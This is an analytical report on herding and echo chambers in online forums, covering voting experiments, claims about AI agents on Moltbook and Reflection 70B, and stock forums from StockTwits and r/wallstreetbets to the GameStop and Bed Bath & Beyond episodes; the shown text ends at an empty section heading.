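Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor measured the effect of a single vote in an experiment on a news site they could not name, similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly divided 101,281 comments into three groups. They gave comments in one group an upvote as soon as they appeared, gave those in another a downvote, and left the rest alone for comparison.

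In an experiment reported by MIT News in 2013, some comments started with a planted upvote. The next person to see one of these comments was 32% more likely to upvote it. The comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating. Downvotes also attracted more downvotes, but they prompted other readers to upvote, and the two reactions cancelled out.

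In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), Taylor, one of the three researchers, concludes that changed opinions account for at least part of the planted votes' effect. The votes could also have changed who voted, perhaps by drawing in cheerful people who upvote everything. The researchers could test this because they observed the same users many times. They found little sign that planted votes attracted a different kind of voter, but people within the same groups did upvote more often. Planted votes also drew attention and increased voting in general.

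The website in that experiment sorted comments by time, so the extra vote could not move a comment up the page, and readers were reacting to the number alone. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit, where votes also affect position. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their software picked new posts and comments from across the site and randomly gave each an upvote, a downvote or nothing. It recorded the scores four days later, and the researchers subtracted their own votes before comparing the scores.

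| Experiment | Items that received votes | One upvote changed the final score by | One downvote changed the final score by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik, Aral and Taylor | Comments on an unnamed news site | +25% | No overall change |
| Glenski and Weninger | Posts on Reddit | +11% | −5% |
| Glenski and Weninger | Comments on Reddit | No significant change | −37% |

An upvoted Reddit post was also about 25% more likely than an untouched one to pass 2,000 points. A few posts collect very high scores, which makes averages on Reddit unstable, but the effects on posts were still significant when the researchers left out the top 1%.

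Both experiments found that one early upvote on a post or comment can have a lasting effect, but their results for downvotes differed. One plausible reason is that Reddit moves downvoted comments down the page, where fewer people see them and can defend them. Neither experiment tested this explanation. If it is right, early downvoters on Reddit can keep many people from seeing an unwelcome comment, including one that corrects a popular mistake.

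A 25% increase adds little to most comments because their scores are low, and no single vote made a worthless post famous. The effect matters more for posts that were already close to wide attention. Real posts also get many early votes, each of which may influence the next.

Muchnik and colleagues found herding on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about economics or information technology. A discussion of an AI model's test scores might resemble the technology stories, while an argument about AI and jobs might resemble the political ones. Matthew Jackson, a Stanford economist who was not involved in the study, asked whether the difference depended on how subjective or emotional a topic is. His question can't be answered from this experiment, which was run years before chatbots became popular.

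The experiments also measured votes rather than beliefs. Someone may upvote a post because others have, without becoming any surer that it is true. People may not notice this influence. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said that other people's votes had little effect on their own. Reddit users are also mostly strangers, so they have few ways besides votes to judge one another. In their data, more than 99.9% of comments replied to someone the commenter had never replied to before.

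### Do popular claims about AI get checked later?

In *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) looked for evidence of this process in discussions of AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. They collected 865 threads posted on two subreddits between 1 January and 6 February 2026. Members of r/moltbook mostly speculate and share impressions about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, while members of r/openclaw mostly help one another set up OpenClaw, a framework for running agents.

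The researchers searched the comments for signs that people were asking for or offering evidence. They counted web links, words such as "source", "proof" and "evidence", and phrases such as "I checked" and "according to". They then compared the highest-scoring quarter of threads in each subreddit with the rest.

On r/moltbook, 33% of high-scoring threads drew at least one such check, compared with 16% of other threads. On r/openclaw, the figures were 54% and 35%. But on r/moltbook, the checks came later in high-scoring threads. Among threads that had a check, the median time to the first one was 4.2 hours in high-scoring threads and about 20 minutes in the others.

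Shi and DiFranzo suggest that readers who see a popular thread assume others have already checked it, and so don't ask. Readers then accept early claims before any evidence arrives, which Shi and DiFranzo call "narrative lock-in". Each reader makes the naive herder's error by treating other people's votes as test results.

The difference in delay is real, but the paper's own figures offer a simpler explanation. The medians include only threads that drew a check, and most threads never did. The paper also reports how many of the first checks arrived within 1, 6 and 24 hours, which is enough to calculate the share of all r/moltbook threads that had a check by each point.

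| Time since the post | High-scoring threads with a check (of 112) | Other threads with a check (of 336) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9% | 12% |
| 6 hours | 19% | 14% |
| 24 hours | 27% | 15% |
| End of the study | 33% | 16% |

After an hour, popular threads were slightly less likely than unpopular ones to contain a check, though the difference was small enough to be chance. After six hours they were more likely to contain one, and by the next day they were almost twice as likely. Checks were absent more often from unpopular threads, although the paper's abstract describes checks in popular threads as delayed or entirely absent.

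Popular threads can have late first checks just because people keep commenting on them. Suppose each comment has a one-in-ten chance of containing a check. A quiet thread gets only two comments, both in the first 20 minutes. It has a 19% chance of being checked, always within those 20 minutes. A busy thread gets the same two comments and then 18 more, spread evenly over the next day. Its chance of being checked is 88%, but the median first check arrives more than five hours after the post. Commenters are equally sceptical in both threads, and at any given time the busy thread is at least as likely to have been checked.

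The 865 real threads had only 1,868 comments between them, or about two each. A thread counted as highly visible if its score was above about 5 on r/moltbook, or 3 or more on r/openclaw. Few readers would take 5 points as a sign that a crowd has checked something. The results may not apply to posts with thousands of votes, where social proof should be much stronger.

The scores also date from the end of the study, so the scores that early commenters saw are unknown. A thread with 8 points in February may have had 1 point when someone asked for a source. Some low-scoring threads were new when the study ended and had had little time to collect votes or checks.

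The r/openclaw results raise a different doubt. The median delay there was 0.00 hours in both groups, so at least half of the first checks came within about 18 seconds of the post. The paper attributes this to a practical community used to sharing evidence. But hardly anybody can read a post and find a source in 18 seconds, so many of these checks were probably automatic replies that contained a link, or posters adding links to their own posts. The researchers read up to 25 of the matching comments in each subreddit to see whether they were genuine checks, but someone can offer a link as evidence without having scrutinized the claim.

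Shi and DiFranzo say they did not show that visibility causes less scrutiny. To test this directly, they propose an experiment in which people would read the same claim about an AI agent with a high or low score and with evidence that arrives early, late or never. For now, the clearest result is that early checking was rare on r/moltbook. About nine in ten threads had no visible request for or offer of evidence in the first hour, whether or not they became popular. Many of them had hardly any comments in which a check could have appeared.

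### How two claims were corrected

Some claims about AI spread widely before anyone tests them decisively. On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced a model called Reflection 70B on X. He called it the best open-source model in the world and published test scores that rivalled those of the leading commercial systems. It was an adapted version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with training that was supposed to help it notice and correct its own mistakes. Enthusiasts shared the announcement widely, and the model was soon one of the most prominent on Hugging Face, a site where people download AI models.

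Because anyone could download Reflection 70B, outsiders could test it. Within days Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reported that the public version did worse than the Llama model it was based on. Shumer said the upload had gone wrong, and the team uploaded the files again, but outsiders still could not match the announced scores. On 10 September Shumer apologised for getting ahead of himself. In early October Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published an account blaming a bug in the testing code for some of the inflated scores.

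The first serious doubts appeared after about two days, the apology after five, and the explanation after about four weeks. This was a quick correction by AI standards, and it depended on the model being public. If a company shows only a video or a table of scores, outsiders may have nothing to test. Even in this case, people who saw the first post had no particular reason to see the later ones, and it is hard to know how many did.

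Moltbook was harder to check, because people disagreed about what they were looking at. The site looks like Reddit, but AI agents write the posts and humans are only supposed to watch. In *When Agents Talk* (2026), the security company 10a Labs counted 228,684 posts from about 39,500 accounts between 28 January and 13 February 2026. Some agents wrote about consciousness, invented religions or expressed hostility to humans, and some human readers took this as a sign that AI systems were developing a society of their own.

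Doubts followed within a week. On 2 February the security firm Wiz reported finding an exposed Moltbook database, which showed about 17,000 people behind some 1.5 million registered agents. Other investigators found many posts written by humans. Anyone could get past the test meant to keep humans out and post through an agent's account. One analysis, cited by 10a Labs, estimated that humans may have influenced most of the active accounts, and attributed the talk of religion and consciousness to human direction.

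According to 10a Labs, people write files that set each Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits, and the agent then posts and replies without further instructions. An agent that writes about its inner life may be following its owner's script, or reacting to other agents that are following theirs. In either case, a person may have set the topic. 10a Labs does not try to settle how much of Moltbook was automatic, and its account suggests there is no simple answer.

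The posts that attracted the most attention were also unrepresentative. Discussions of philosophy and identity got far more engagement on average than those in the larger technical groups, where agents discussed memory, debugging and tools. A person who read only the most popular posts would therefore have overestimated how much the agents wondered about their own existence. People who share screenshots select posts in the same way, since a post about an agent's soul is more entertaining than one about a routine task.

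The threads that Shi and DiFranzo collected from r/moltbook end on 6 February, so they come largely from the first ten days of this argument. During those days, readers would have needed access to the site's database to know how many people were behind the accounts. They could reasonably have asked a commenter for a source, but the commenter would probably have had none.

### Automated accounts and votes

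Automated accounts can make a claim look more popular than it is. On Moltbook, 10a Labs found two coordinated campaigns that published thousands of posts within minutes. At the peak, about 5,000 posts appeared in a single minute, more than 2% of the seventeen-day sample. Counting posts would therefore overstate how lively the agents' society was. The number of registered agents, 1.5 million, was an even worse measure, because only about 39,500 accounts wrote the posts in the sample.

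A site for AI agents is an extreme case, but automated votes have also worked on a site for humans. Glenski and Weninger's software cast about 129,000 votes on Reddit over five months. The researchers periodically checked that Reddit had not blocked their accounts, and were confident that every vote counted. Reddit has had years to improve its defences since then, and a campaign to promote one AI company would leave a more obvious pattern than their software, which voted at random across the site.

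Aral warned in 2013 that marketers and political operatives could profit from creating a false appearance of popularity. Companies that sell AI products, investors who own shares in them, and campaigners on either side of arguments about regulation have similar reasons to run such a campaign. It would not need to persuade many people directly. The voting experiments suggest that it could add a few upvotes in the first minutes, when each one raises a post's ranking most, and leave real readers to add the rest.

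## What have studies of stock forums found?

Stock forums provide better evidence about belief than the voting experiments do. StockTwits users can tag their posts as bullish or bearish and cannot delete old ones, so their mistakes stay on the record. The share price shows within days whether acting on the opinion would have made money. By contrast, people who think AI will "soon" replace programmers seldom name a date, and no market prices the claim daily.

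Stock prices are an imperfect measure of how good a forum's opinions were. They move for reasons that no one could have foreseen, so researchers need thousands of opinions to tell skill from luck. They also rise when many people buy, so a large enough forum can make its own forecast come true for a while. A forum's expectations do not raise an AI model's test scores in this way. All of this research is about investors, so applying it to AI forums means reasoning by analogy.

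### Do investors seek out people who agree with them?

An echo chamber is a setting where people mostly meet views they already hold and learn to distrust outsiders. Investors have good reason to avoid one, because ignoring bad news about a share can cost them money. In *Echo Chambers*, Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins (2021) tested whether they do. They collected 33 million posts that about 400,000 StockTwits users had tagged as bullish or bearish between January 2013 and June 2020, along with 14.3 million decisions to follow another user, which adds that user's later posts to the follower's feed.

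Users mostly chose to follow people who agreed with them. In the 50 days after calling a share bullish, users followed an average of 0.37 more people who were also bullish on it. Users who had called the same share bearish followed 0.08 more bulls, so bulls were about five times as likely as bears to follow a bull. Bears likewise preferred to follow other bears. Over the 50 days, a bull saw 62 more bullish messages and 24 fewer bearish ones than a bear did.

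The fivefold difference may partly reflect good news, which makes more users bullish and so gives bulls more bulls to follow. To remove this effect, the researchers compared users who posted about the same share on the same day. About 4.5% of posts led the user to follow more bulls than bears within five days, and the rate was 2.4 percentage points higher after bullish posts than after bearish ones. The gap fell to 1.1 points when they compared bullish and bearish posts by the same person about the same share. Much of the original difference therefore probably came from differences between people who are usually bullish and those who are not, but a clear preference for agreement remained.

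Bears could not easily avoid opposing views, because about 80% of all tagged posts were bullish. Around 65% of what a bear saw about a share was bullish, compared with 95% for a bull. By that measure, only the bulls were close to being in an echo chamber. The data show whom people listened to, but not whether they distrusted everyone else.

Users preferred to follow people who agreed with them even when they had money at stake. Those who said they had just traded a share were two to three times as likely to follow like-minded people as those who gave an opinion without trading. The preference was also nearly twice as strong on days when companies announced their earnings, even though everyone could read the same figures. It was about 29% weaker among self-described professionals, but still present. If a share fell in the days after a user posted a bullish opinion of it, that user became less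 likely to keep following other bulls.

Cookson and colleagues then asked whether the opinions were any good. They measured each share's return over the next five trading days and subtracted the return of the whole market. Shares that users had called bullish did about 1.9 percentage points worse than shares they had called bearish, so a trader would have done better to bet against the average post. The gap depended on what the user had been reading:

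| Messages in the user's feed over the previous 30 days | Bullish shares trailed bearish ones over 5 trading days by | Over 10 trading days by |
|---|---|---|
| All on one side | 2.3 points | 3.2 points |
| Evenly split | 1.4 points | 1.7 points |

Adjusting for users' experience barely changed these results. Opinions from users with mixed feeds were less bad, but still bad on average. The study cannot show that one-sided feeds caused the extra losses, since people with strong convictions may both seek agreement and judge shares badly. The researchers saw posts rather than trading accounts, so they calculated returns as if someone had acted on every post.

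StockTwits users often split into two camps that kept disagreeing for weeks, whereas the cascade models describe a group that settles on one answer. In one comparison, 51% of users saw only one side of an argument on a given day, while 38% would have if messages had reached users at random. People in either camp could easily have thought that nearly everyone agreed with them. The same could happen to people who follow only AI enthusiasts or only people worried about AI, although StockTwits data cannot show whether it does.

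Bears kept most to the company of other bears around assets that had risen for years, including Tesla, Bitcoin and a fund that tracks the whole American market. Six of the ten shares whose bulls kept most to the company of other bulls belonged to drug or medical technology firms. Some of these firms' main products were still in clinical trials, so nobody yet knew whether they would work.

### Do peers change anyone's mind?

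Bullish StockTwits users may follow other bulls only after making up their own minds, so their choice of whom to follow does not prove a peer effect. In *Social contagion and asset prices*, Semenova and Winkler (2022) looked for such an effect in r/wallstreetbets posts from January 2012 to July 2020. They left out the 2021 GameStop episode to study the forum before it attracted more bots and professional investors.

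Reddit posts have no bullish or bearish tags, so Semenova and Winkler trained a model to sort them into bullish, bearish and neutral, using nearly 5,000 hand-labelled posts. The model matched the human label on 70% of test posts. They kept the 111,765 posts that mentioned exactly one stock.

The main difficulty in these studies was telling posters' influence on each other apart from common shocks. Suppose Jana writes on Monday that a chipmaker's shares might rise a little, and on Friday that they will soar. In between, Karl and Lena post enthusiastically about the same company. Jana may have caught their enthusiasm. But if the company announced record orders on Wednesday, all three may have been reacting to that news, and Jana may not have read the others' posts.

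Semenova and Winkler adjusted for some of this directly, by controlling for Jana's opinion on Monday, the usual mood about that share, and its recent price changes. But news can change people's opinions in ways that the price does not capture, so they also used an instrumental variable, which is something that predicts the suspected cause but that the rival explanation could not have affected. Their instrument was what Karl and Lena had written about the same company before Monday. People tend to stick to their opinions about a share, so Karl's old posts help to predict his new ones, and Wednesday's announcement cannot have changed what he wrote a month earlier.

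Semenova and Winkler first predicted each peer's current opinion from that peer's old posts alone. Then they tested whether Jana's Friday post was more bullish when the predictions for her peers were more bullish. In effect, this compares people who happened to post after a group of long-standing bulls with people who happened to post after a group of long-standing bears. The method relies on peers being around by chance. Semenova and Winkler argue that this is largely true on Reddit, where people come and go at different times and do not choose whose posts they see as StockTwits users do.

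They also tried a narrower definition of peers. If Jana had commented on one of Karl's posts, he counted as her peer, and if Karl had earlier commented on one of Lena's, they used Lena's opinion to predict his. This definition shows more precisely who could have influenced whom, but Jana chose to comment on Karl's post, so her peers are no longer random.

Both versions estimate how much a user's own odds of being bullish rather than bearish rise when the odds for the user's peers double.

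| Who counted as a peer | Rise in the user's odds, without the instrument | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| People who posted about the share between the user's two posts | 4% | 14% |
| People whose posts the user had commented on | 4% | 24% |

The study's headline figure of 19% combines the two results that used the instrument. The effect on any one person is modest. If Jana had a 50% chance of being bullish, and her peers went from evenly split to two to one in favour of the share, that chance would rise to about 54%.

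The instrument made the estimates larger, which is odd. If common shocks had inflated peers' apparent influence, removing them should have made the estimates smaller. A likely reason is that the computer model made random errors in measuring peers' opinions. Such errors make peers' influence look weaker than it is, and an instrument can correct for much of this.

But the instrument may not have excluded all the news it was supposed to. Good news about the chipmaker could bring long-standing bulls like Karl back to the forum that week, so Jana would meet more of them just when she had her own reasons for optimism. Semenova and Winkler checked for other hidden causes by replacing each user's peers with random people who had posted before the user's first post, and separately by randomly rearranging who had commented on whom. They found no effect in either case, but these checks would not detect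 news that affects who turns up. The study is good evidence that peers influenced one another, though the size of the effect is much less certain.

Semenova and Winkler also used a simple model to work out how influence of this strength would affect a whole forum. The forum's mood runs from −1, when everyone is bearish, to +1, when everyone is bullish. If the price does not change, the next period's mood is tanh(α × mood), where α is the strength of influence and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and +1. When α is greater than 1, a slight lean in either direction grows until most people agree. With α at 1.5, for example, a slight bullish lean grows to about 0.86. When α is less than 1, the mood fades. They estimated α at about 0.2, which would reduce a mood of 0.5 to about 0.1 in one period. In this model, copying was too weak to sustain the forum's enthusiasm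 without new price rises or other news.

Users also tended to discuss the same stocks as one another. When the proportion of active posters discussing a company rose from 10% to 20%, its odds of being discussed the next week, relative to little-discussed stocks, roughly tripled. A further rise to 30% roughly halved those odds, much as an epidemic slows when few people are left to infect. Past price rises also attracted discussion, but whether the forum had been right about a stock did little to explain how much people discussed it later. Semenova and Winkler do not claim that these patterns are causal.

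Other studies suggest that common shocks influence what people discuss more than what they think of it. *The Social Signal* compared three social platforms for investors and found that more than two-thirds of the daily variation in which companies people discussed was common to all three, while their bullishness or bearishness was almost unrelated across platforms. *Wisdom of the Crowds or Ignorance of the Masses?* (2023) found that r/wallstreetbets users generally posted in reaction to price moves, most noticeably with meme stocks. This means that a share's price has often already risen by the time a forum fills with excited posts about it.

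### What happened with GameStop?

A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back later for less. If the price rises, short sellers lose money, and some buy the share back to limit their losses. Their purchases can push the price up further, which forces more short sellers to buy. Traders call this a short squeeze.

In 2019 Keith Gill, a member of r/wallstreetbets, bought into GameStop, a struggling chain of video game shops, and began posting regular updates on his investment. In October 2020 another member posted a video explaining how the forum could squeeze Melvin Capital, a hedge fund that had bet heavily against the company. On 11 January 2021 GameStop announced new directors with experience in online retail, and three days later its share price jumped 57%. The rise sped up from 22 January. Elon Musk tweeted a link to the forum on 26 January, and the price peaked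 two days later. That day the trading app Robinhood, which many members used, stopped customers from buying more shares, and the price fell sharply at the start of February. Melvin Capital lost 53% on its investments in January.

An October 2021 staff report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, suggests that the short squeeze mattered less to the GameStop episode than in the popular story of amateurs using it to beat a hedge fund. Nearly 900,000 individual accounts traded GameStop on 27 January alone, according to Shacknews' *SEC issues GameStop (GME) report on what happened in January 2021* (2021). Short sellers did buy shares back as the price rose, but Vice reports that their purchases were a small fraction of all the buying, and the price stayed high after they had finished. The SEC's staff thought that positive sentiment, rather than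 short sellers' purchases, had kept it up.

The staff could not tell why people were so positive. Some buyers may have wanted to keep the squeeze going, and others may have believed in the company. The University of Kansas' *Social media discussions fueled 'meme stock' events and significant short squeezes* describes research by Angel Tengulov that gives squeezes a larger role. He attributes them to online discussion combined with heavy short selling. The two accounts are partly compatible, since hope of a squeeze could have drawn in far more buyers than there were short sellers who had to buy.

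Whether this was herding on a belief also depends on the buyers' motives, which trading records don't show. Some may have bought because the forum persuaded them that GameStop was a good business. Others may have had no opinion of the business and bought because they expected a crowd of buyers to push up the price. Their best choice depended on what the other buyers would do, as in a bank run.

Lucchini, Aiello and colleagues (2021), in *From Reddit to Wall Street*, studied how the forum got so many people to act together. They looked for members who had posted proof that they had money at stake, usually a screenshot from a trading app. The forum had labels for such posts, and members could use the "You Only Live Once" label, meant for risky bets, only if they had at least $10,000 at risk in options or $25,000 in shares. Between late November 2020 and early February 2021, the researchers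 counted 36,128 posts with proof from 30,133 people, about one in fifteen of those who discussed GameStop.

Most of the people who posted proof early on were central to the forum's discussions and had exchanged replies with many other members. Members on the fringes began posting proof in large numbers only after the price had risen a long way. Lucchini and colleagues conclude that a small committed group started the collective action, and that its success then drew in everyone else.

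They also say that commitment came before the price surges, though this is clearer for the later surge than the first. Posts with proof rose tenfold on 14 January, the same day as the 57% jump and just after the news about the directors. They kept increasing for eleven days without another jump in the price, which then rose by 92% in one day. General attention, such as the total number of posts, grew only after the price did.

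The study has no equivalent of the instrumental variable, so it cannot show how many later buyers copied the early ones and how many reacted to the news or the price. A screenshot shows that its owner believes in a bet, but it is not evidence that the bet is good. The study also covers only one case. *Self-induced consensus of Reddit users to characterise the GameStop short squeeze* (2021) notes that members coordinated partly on the chat service Discord, which Reddit data miss.

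Lucchini and colleagues measured the forum's sense of group identity during these weeks by how often members wrote "we" rather than "I". It peaked after Citron Research, a firm known for betting against shares, predicted that GameStop would fall and called the buyers "suckers at this poker game", and again when the price was rising fastest. The researchers think this sense of identity was a result of the campaign rather than its cause, although it may have helped to keep the campaign going. The forum's slang for members who held on to their shares through turbulence was "diamond hands".

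### Was r/wallstreetbets ever worth listening to?

The best evidence that it was comes from *Place Your Bets?* (Bradley, Hanousek and colleagues, 2024), which examines "due diligence" reports, posts in which a member analyses a company and recommends buying or selling its shares. Members label their own reports, and moderators check the labels. A 2023 version of the study covered 5,015 reports from July 2018 to June 2021, according to a summary on the website Alpha Architect.

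Before the GameStop squeeze, the reports contained real information. Each additional report recommending a share was associated with a return 5.2% higher over the following month, or 2.3% higher excluding GameStop and the cinema chain AMC, another meme stock. According to Such Science's *New study finds Wallstreetbets tips have declined in predictive value since 2021*, a company that received a positive report in the five days before its earnings announcement was also about 5.4 percentage points more likely to beat analysts' forecasts. This matters because buying by forum members can raise a company's share price but not its profits.

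The reports predicted returns best when commenters agreed with them, so readers who treated that agreement as social proof would have been right to do so at that time.

From January 2021 the reports no longer predicted returns, and analysts tended to revise their earnings forecasts in the opposite direction to the one the reports implied. The forum had grown from about 500,000 users in July 2018 to 10.7 million in June 2021, and many of the newcomers had heard of it because of GameStop. The share of reports that focused on price pressure, meaning the effect of many people buying at once, rose by 165%. The share about companies that were already attracting a lot of attention rose by 75%. The reports lost most of their value in these two groups.

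Bradley and colleagues think the GameStop squeeze changed the culture of r/wallstreetbets. Early 2021 was an unusual time for the whole market, so they also checked whether the same change happened on Seeking Alpha, a website where editors review investors' articles before publication. Its contributors wrote no more about speculative shares after the squeeze than before, so the change was not common to every investment site. But the study followed the forum for only about six months after the squeeze, and its culture may have recovered since.

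In *Talking About Stocks*, Balakina and Seim (2026) show how a crowd of newcomers can change what a forum discusses. They identified 6.8 million Reddit users who first posted in a stock forum between January 2015 and July 2026, and looked at what each had discussed over the previous year. The largest wave arrived during the GameStop episode, when people from gambling forums were also most likely to join. These people tended to choose r/wallstreetbets and forums about options or very cheap shares, while people who had discussed saving and budgeting favoured a forum about index funds.

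Balakina and Seim found that a share's price moved more when people from gambling forums dominated the discussion of it than when savers did. The difference disappeared when they compared discussions of the same company. The gamblers had chosen more volatile shares, and there was no sign that their talk affected prices more. This fits the finding that reports about attention-grabbing shares multiplied after the GameStop episode. Balakina and Seim did not test whether anyone's advice was good.

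Other researchers doubt that the forum was ever well informed. Alpha Architect also describes a study by Ryan Chacon, Thibaut Morillon and Ruixiang Wang, who calculated the returns from following 221,255 recommendations from 2012 to early 2021. They found no profit after adjusting for risk, whether investors held the shares for a day or a year. The results were similar when they left out 2021. Among the 40 most frequent posters, the average gain over two days was 0.25%, and more of them lost than gained. Wildi's *Is there good investment advice on r/wallstreetbets?* found little or no signal either in the forum's overall mood or in due diligence reports, except for meme stocks.

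Tolga Buz and Gerard de Melo reached the opposite conclusion in *Democratization of Retail Trading* (2023), finding that the forum's recommendations kept up with those of the best investment banks. But they compared average returns, which can be high for risky shares in a rising market even if the people who chose them have no skill.

Some of this disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Chacon and his co-authors tested buy and sell suggestions from the whole forum, while Bradley and colleagues tested a few thousand reports labelled as due diligence. Both could be right if a small group of members did useful research and most of the other suggestions were noise. Wildi's result is harder to reconcile with Bradley and colleagues' because he also looked at due diligence reports. Their evidence is stronger than his because the reports they studied predicted company earnings as well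 as share prices, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact size of the returns.

If these findings are right, some members of the forum found out things that professional analysts had missed, despite its informality and love of gambling. But its good record before 2021 was not a reliable guide afterwards, because the members and their aims changed while the name and the labels stayed the same. By analogy, an AI forum that grew quickly after a famous product launch could become less useful, and its old members' good forecasts would be little help in judging the new members. The stock studies cannot show that this has happened.

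Even the researchers changed their conclusion. In *Place your bets?*, an early version of the same study, Bradley, Hanousek and colleagues (2021) reported that shares rose by 1.1% in the two days around a buy recommendation and by nearly 5% over the next quarter. They concluded that both the writers and users of the reports were skilled, and that regulators were wrong to worry. In the version they published three years later, they warned the forum's 10 million subscribers to be cautious about its research.

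## How do online groups defend a belief when the evidence turns against it?

In the cascade models, one modest piece of public news can overturn a belief that thousands of people share, but some online groups have kept a belief through much worse news. In April 2023 Bed Bath & Beyond, an American homeware chain, filed for bankruptcy and warned shareholders that their shares would become worthless. Some people kept buying them, and late that year, after the shares had ceased to exist, more than 250 holders travelled to Florida to meet one another.

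### The shareholders who stayed

Many GameStop shareholders admired the company's chairman, Ryan Cohen, and some followed him when he bought into Bed Bath & Beyond in 2022. According to Fortune's *Bed Bath & Beyond shares plummet again after Cohen exits company* (2022), a filing that August showed he held more than 9.4 million shares, including options that would pay off only if the price rose above $60. The price had been about $11 the Friday before, so he seemed to be staying for the long term. Three days later he had sold everything, and the shares opened 43% lower the next morning.

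Anyone who had bought because Cohen did now had a reason to sell. Instead, according to Shacknews' *Bed Bath & Beyond's (BBBY) bankruptcy is a blessing for GameStop (GME) investors*, rumours spread on Twitter and Reddit that he would buy all or part of the company. The rumours continued after the bankruptcy. Fortune (2023) reported in July that holders had found a trademark application from a company called Teddy Holdings, which planned an online shop for towels, picture frames and bedtime stories. Its address matched that of Cohen's book publisher. Some holders concluded that he would use Teddy to rescue Bed Bath & Beyond, although the bankrupt company had already sold its brand.

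Later that month the company published its bankruptcy plan. Shareholders would receive nothing and the stock would be "canceled, released and extinguished", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary. The Deep Dive reported that unsecured creditors would recover about $60 million, or 2.5% of the $2.4 billion they were owed. Shareholders are normally paid after creditors, so a rescuer would have had to provide another $2.34 billion before the shares were worth anything. The price fell 11% to 32 cents, and trading continued.

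A price of 32 cents does not show how many people believed in the rescue, because a trader who bought in early May, at less than 8 cents, could have quadrupled her money without believing anything about Teddy. The holders who stayed after the shares disappeared at the end of September are better evidence, because they had nothing left to trade. In late December their newsletter, Mother Squeezer (2023), told readers that a lot had happened since the bankruptcy but that the mainstream media had been "almost completely silent" about it. Its writers had been reading court filings and joining group voice calls. The newsletter blamed journalists for the silence, which most people would take as a sign that the story was over.

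GameStop's shareholders had already seen one short squeeze. On 15 March 2021, some weeks later, members who expected a second and much larger one started a forum called r/Superstonk, which grew to over a million members. In *From Memes to Movements*, Han (2024) studied the titles of posts there and on three related forums. The movement's shared goal was "MOASS", the mother of all short squeezes, which was supposed to redistribute wealth around the world.

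The idea had a factual starting point. In January 2021 short sellers had sold more borrowed GameStop shares than were available for trading, which is possible because whoever buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. The SEC's staff later reported that short sellers had bought shares back as the price rose, which would leave much less to squeeze. Forum members commonly replied that the short sellers had hidden their positions and that the regulator had missed this or was protecting them. This theory let them interpret a falling price as manipulation and a rising price as the start of the squeeze.

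The GameStop belief also had no deadline, whereas a court had to settle what Bed Bath & Beyond's shareholders would get. And GameStop believers were occasionally rewarded, as when Keith Gill returned to X in May 2024 after nearly three years and the company's shares rose by 60% in a day.

### Learning to distrust outsiders

*Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, distinguishes two kinds of group that people often call echo chambers. An epistemic bubble is a group that does not hear from relevant outsiders, perhaps by accident. Members of a true echo chamber may hear from outsiders all the time, as GameStop holders did whenever they read the financial news, but they have learned to distrust them.

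The difference matters because the remedies differ. Nguyen argues that simply showing people the missing evidence can burst a bubble, but may make an echo chamber stronger. Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a Bed Bath & Beyond holder is 80% sure that Cohen is coming, and a newspaper publishes an article that ridicules the idea. How she should react depends on what she thinks of newspapers:

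| What the holder believes about the newspaper | Chance of a hostile article if Cohen is coming | Chance if he is not | Her belief after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It usually gets such things right | 30% | 90% | 57% |
| It attacks whatever it is told to attack | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| It attacks true stories most, to make people sell | 90% | 60% | 86% |

In every row, the believer reasons correctly from what she believes. If she accepts the last row, each hostile article makes her more certain. Nguyen argues more generally that a member of an echo chamber can think carefully and still be misled, because the group has already told her whom to trust. He thinks she may have to rebuild her beliefs almost from scratch to get out.

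Text and interview studies of the stock forums did find this distrust of outside sources. Nani (2023), in *Stocks, Memes, and Desperation Capitalism*, an ethnography of r/wallstreetbets, found that members trusted one another more than they trusted institutions. *The GameStop saga* describes how members of that forum, and later of r/GME, challenged the established media's account of events as coverage of them turned from amused to negative. Gendron, Madelaine and colleagues read the 150 most upvoted "due diligence" posts on r/wallstreetbets, interviewed eight members, and concluded that the forum had developed its own popular expertise. Such expertise can let members reject outside experts without feeling uninformed.

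Some of the distrust was reasonable. Robinhood did stop its customers from buying GameStop, and some of the forum's early reports contained information that analysts lacked. These studies also don't show that distrust kept people holding the stock. Followers on StockTwits chose to listen to people who agreed with them, which is evidence of bubbles but little evidence about trust. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) warns that researchers have defined bubbles and echo chambers in so many ways, and sometimes not at all, that their findings are hard to compare.

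### Talking mostly to people who agree

Group polarisation is the tendency of like-minded people to adopt more extreme views after talking to one another. In 1969 the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported that French students who liked President de Gaulle liked him more after a group discussion, and that students who were cool towards Americans became cooler. In a later American experiment, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie assembled small groups from two Colorado communities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Members stated their views privately before and after discussing climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, and views within each group became more alike.

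A group can have good reason to become more confident after its members compare notes. Suppose five people each have independent evidence that makes them 70% sure of something. Once they share it, they should all be about 99% sure, because the combined evidence is much stronger. But if all five got their evidence from the same article, they should stay at 70%. People in a discussion often can't tell which situation they are in, and in experiments, groups have grown more extreme and more confident when their members had learned very little from one another.

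A like-minded group also produces mostly arguments for what it already believes. According to the court papers, shareholders would get nothing, but a voice call of committed holders could probably produce a dozen reasons why this did not matter and hardly any why it did. A member who listened to all of them fairly would still come away more confident. This is an inference from the laboratory results, not a finding about the calls. Han's study doesn't settle it either, because post titles show what a forum discussed but not whether any particular member grew more confident.

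### When the doubters leave

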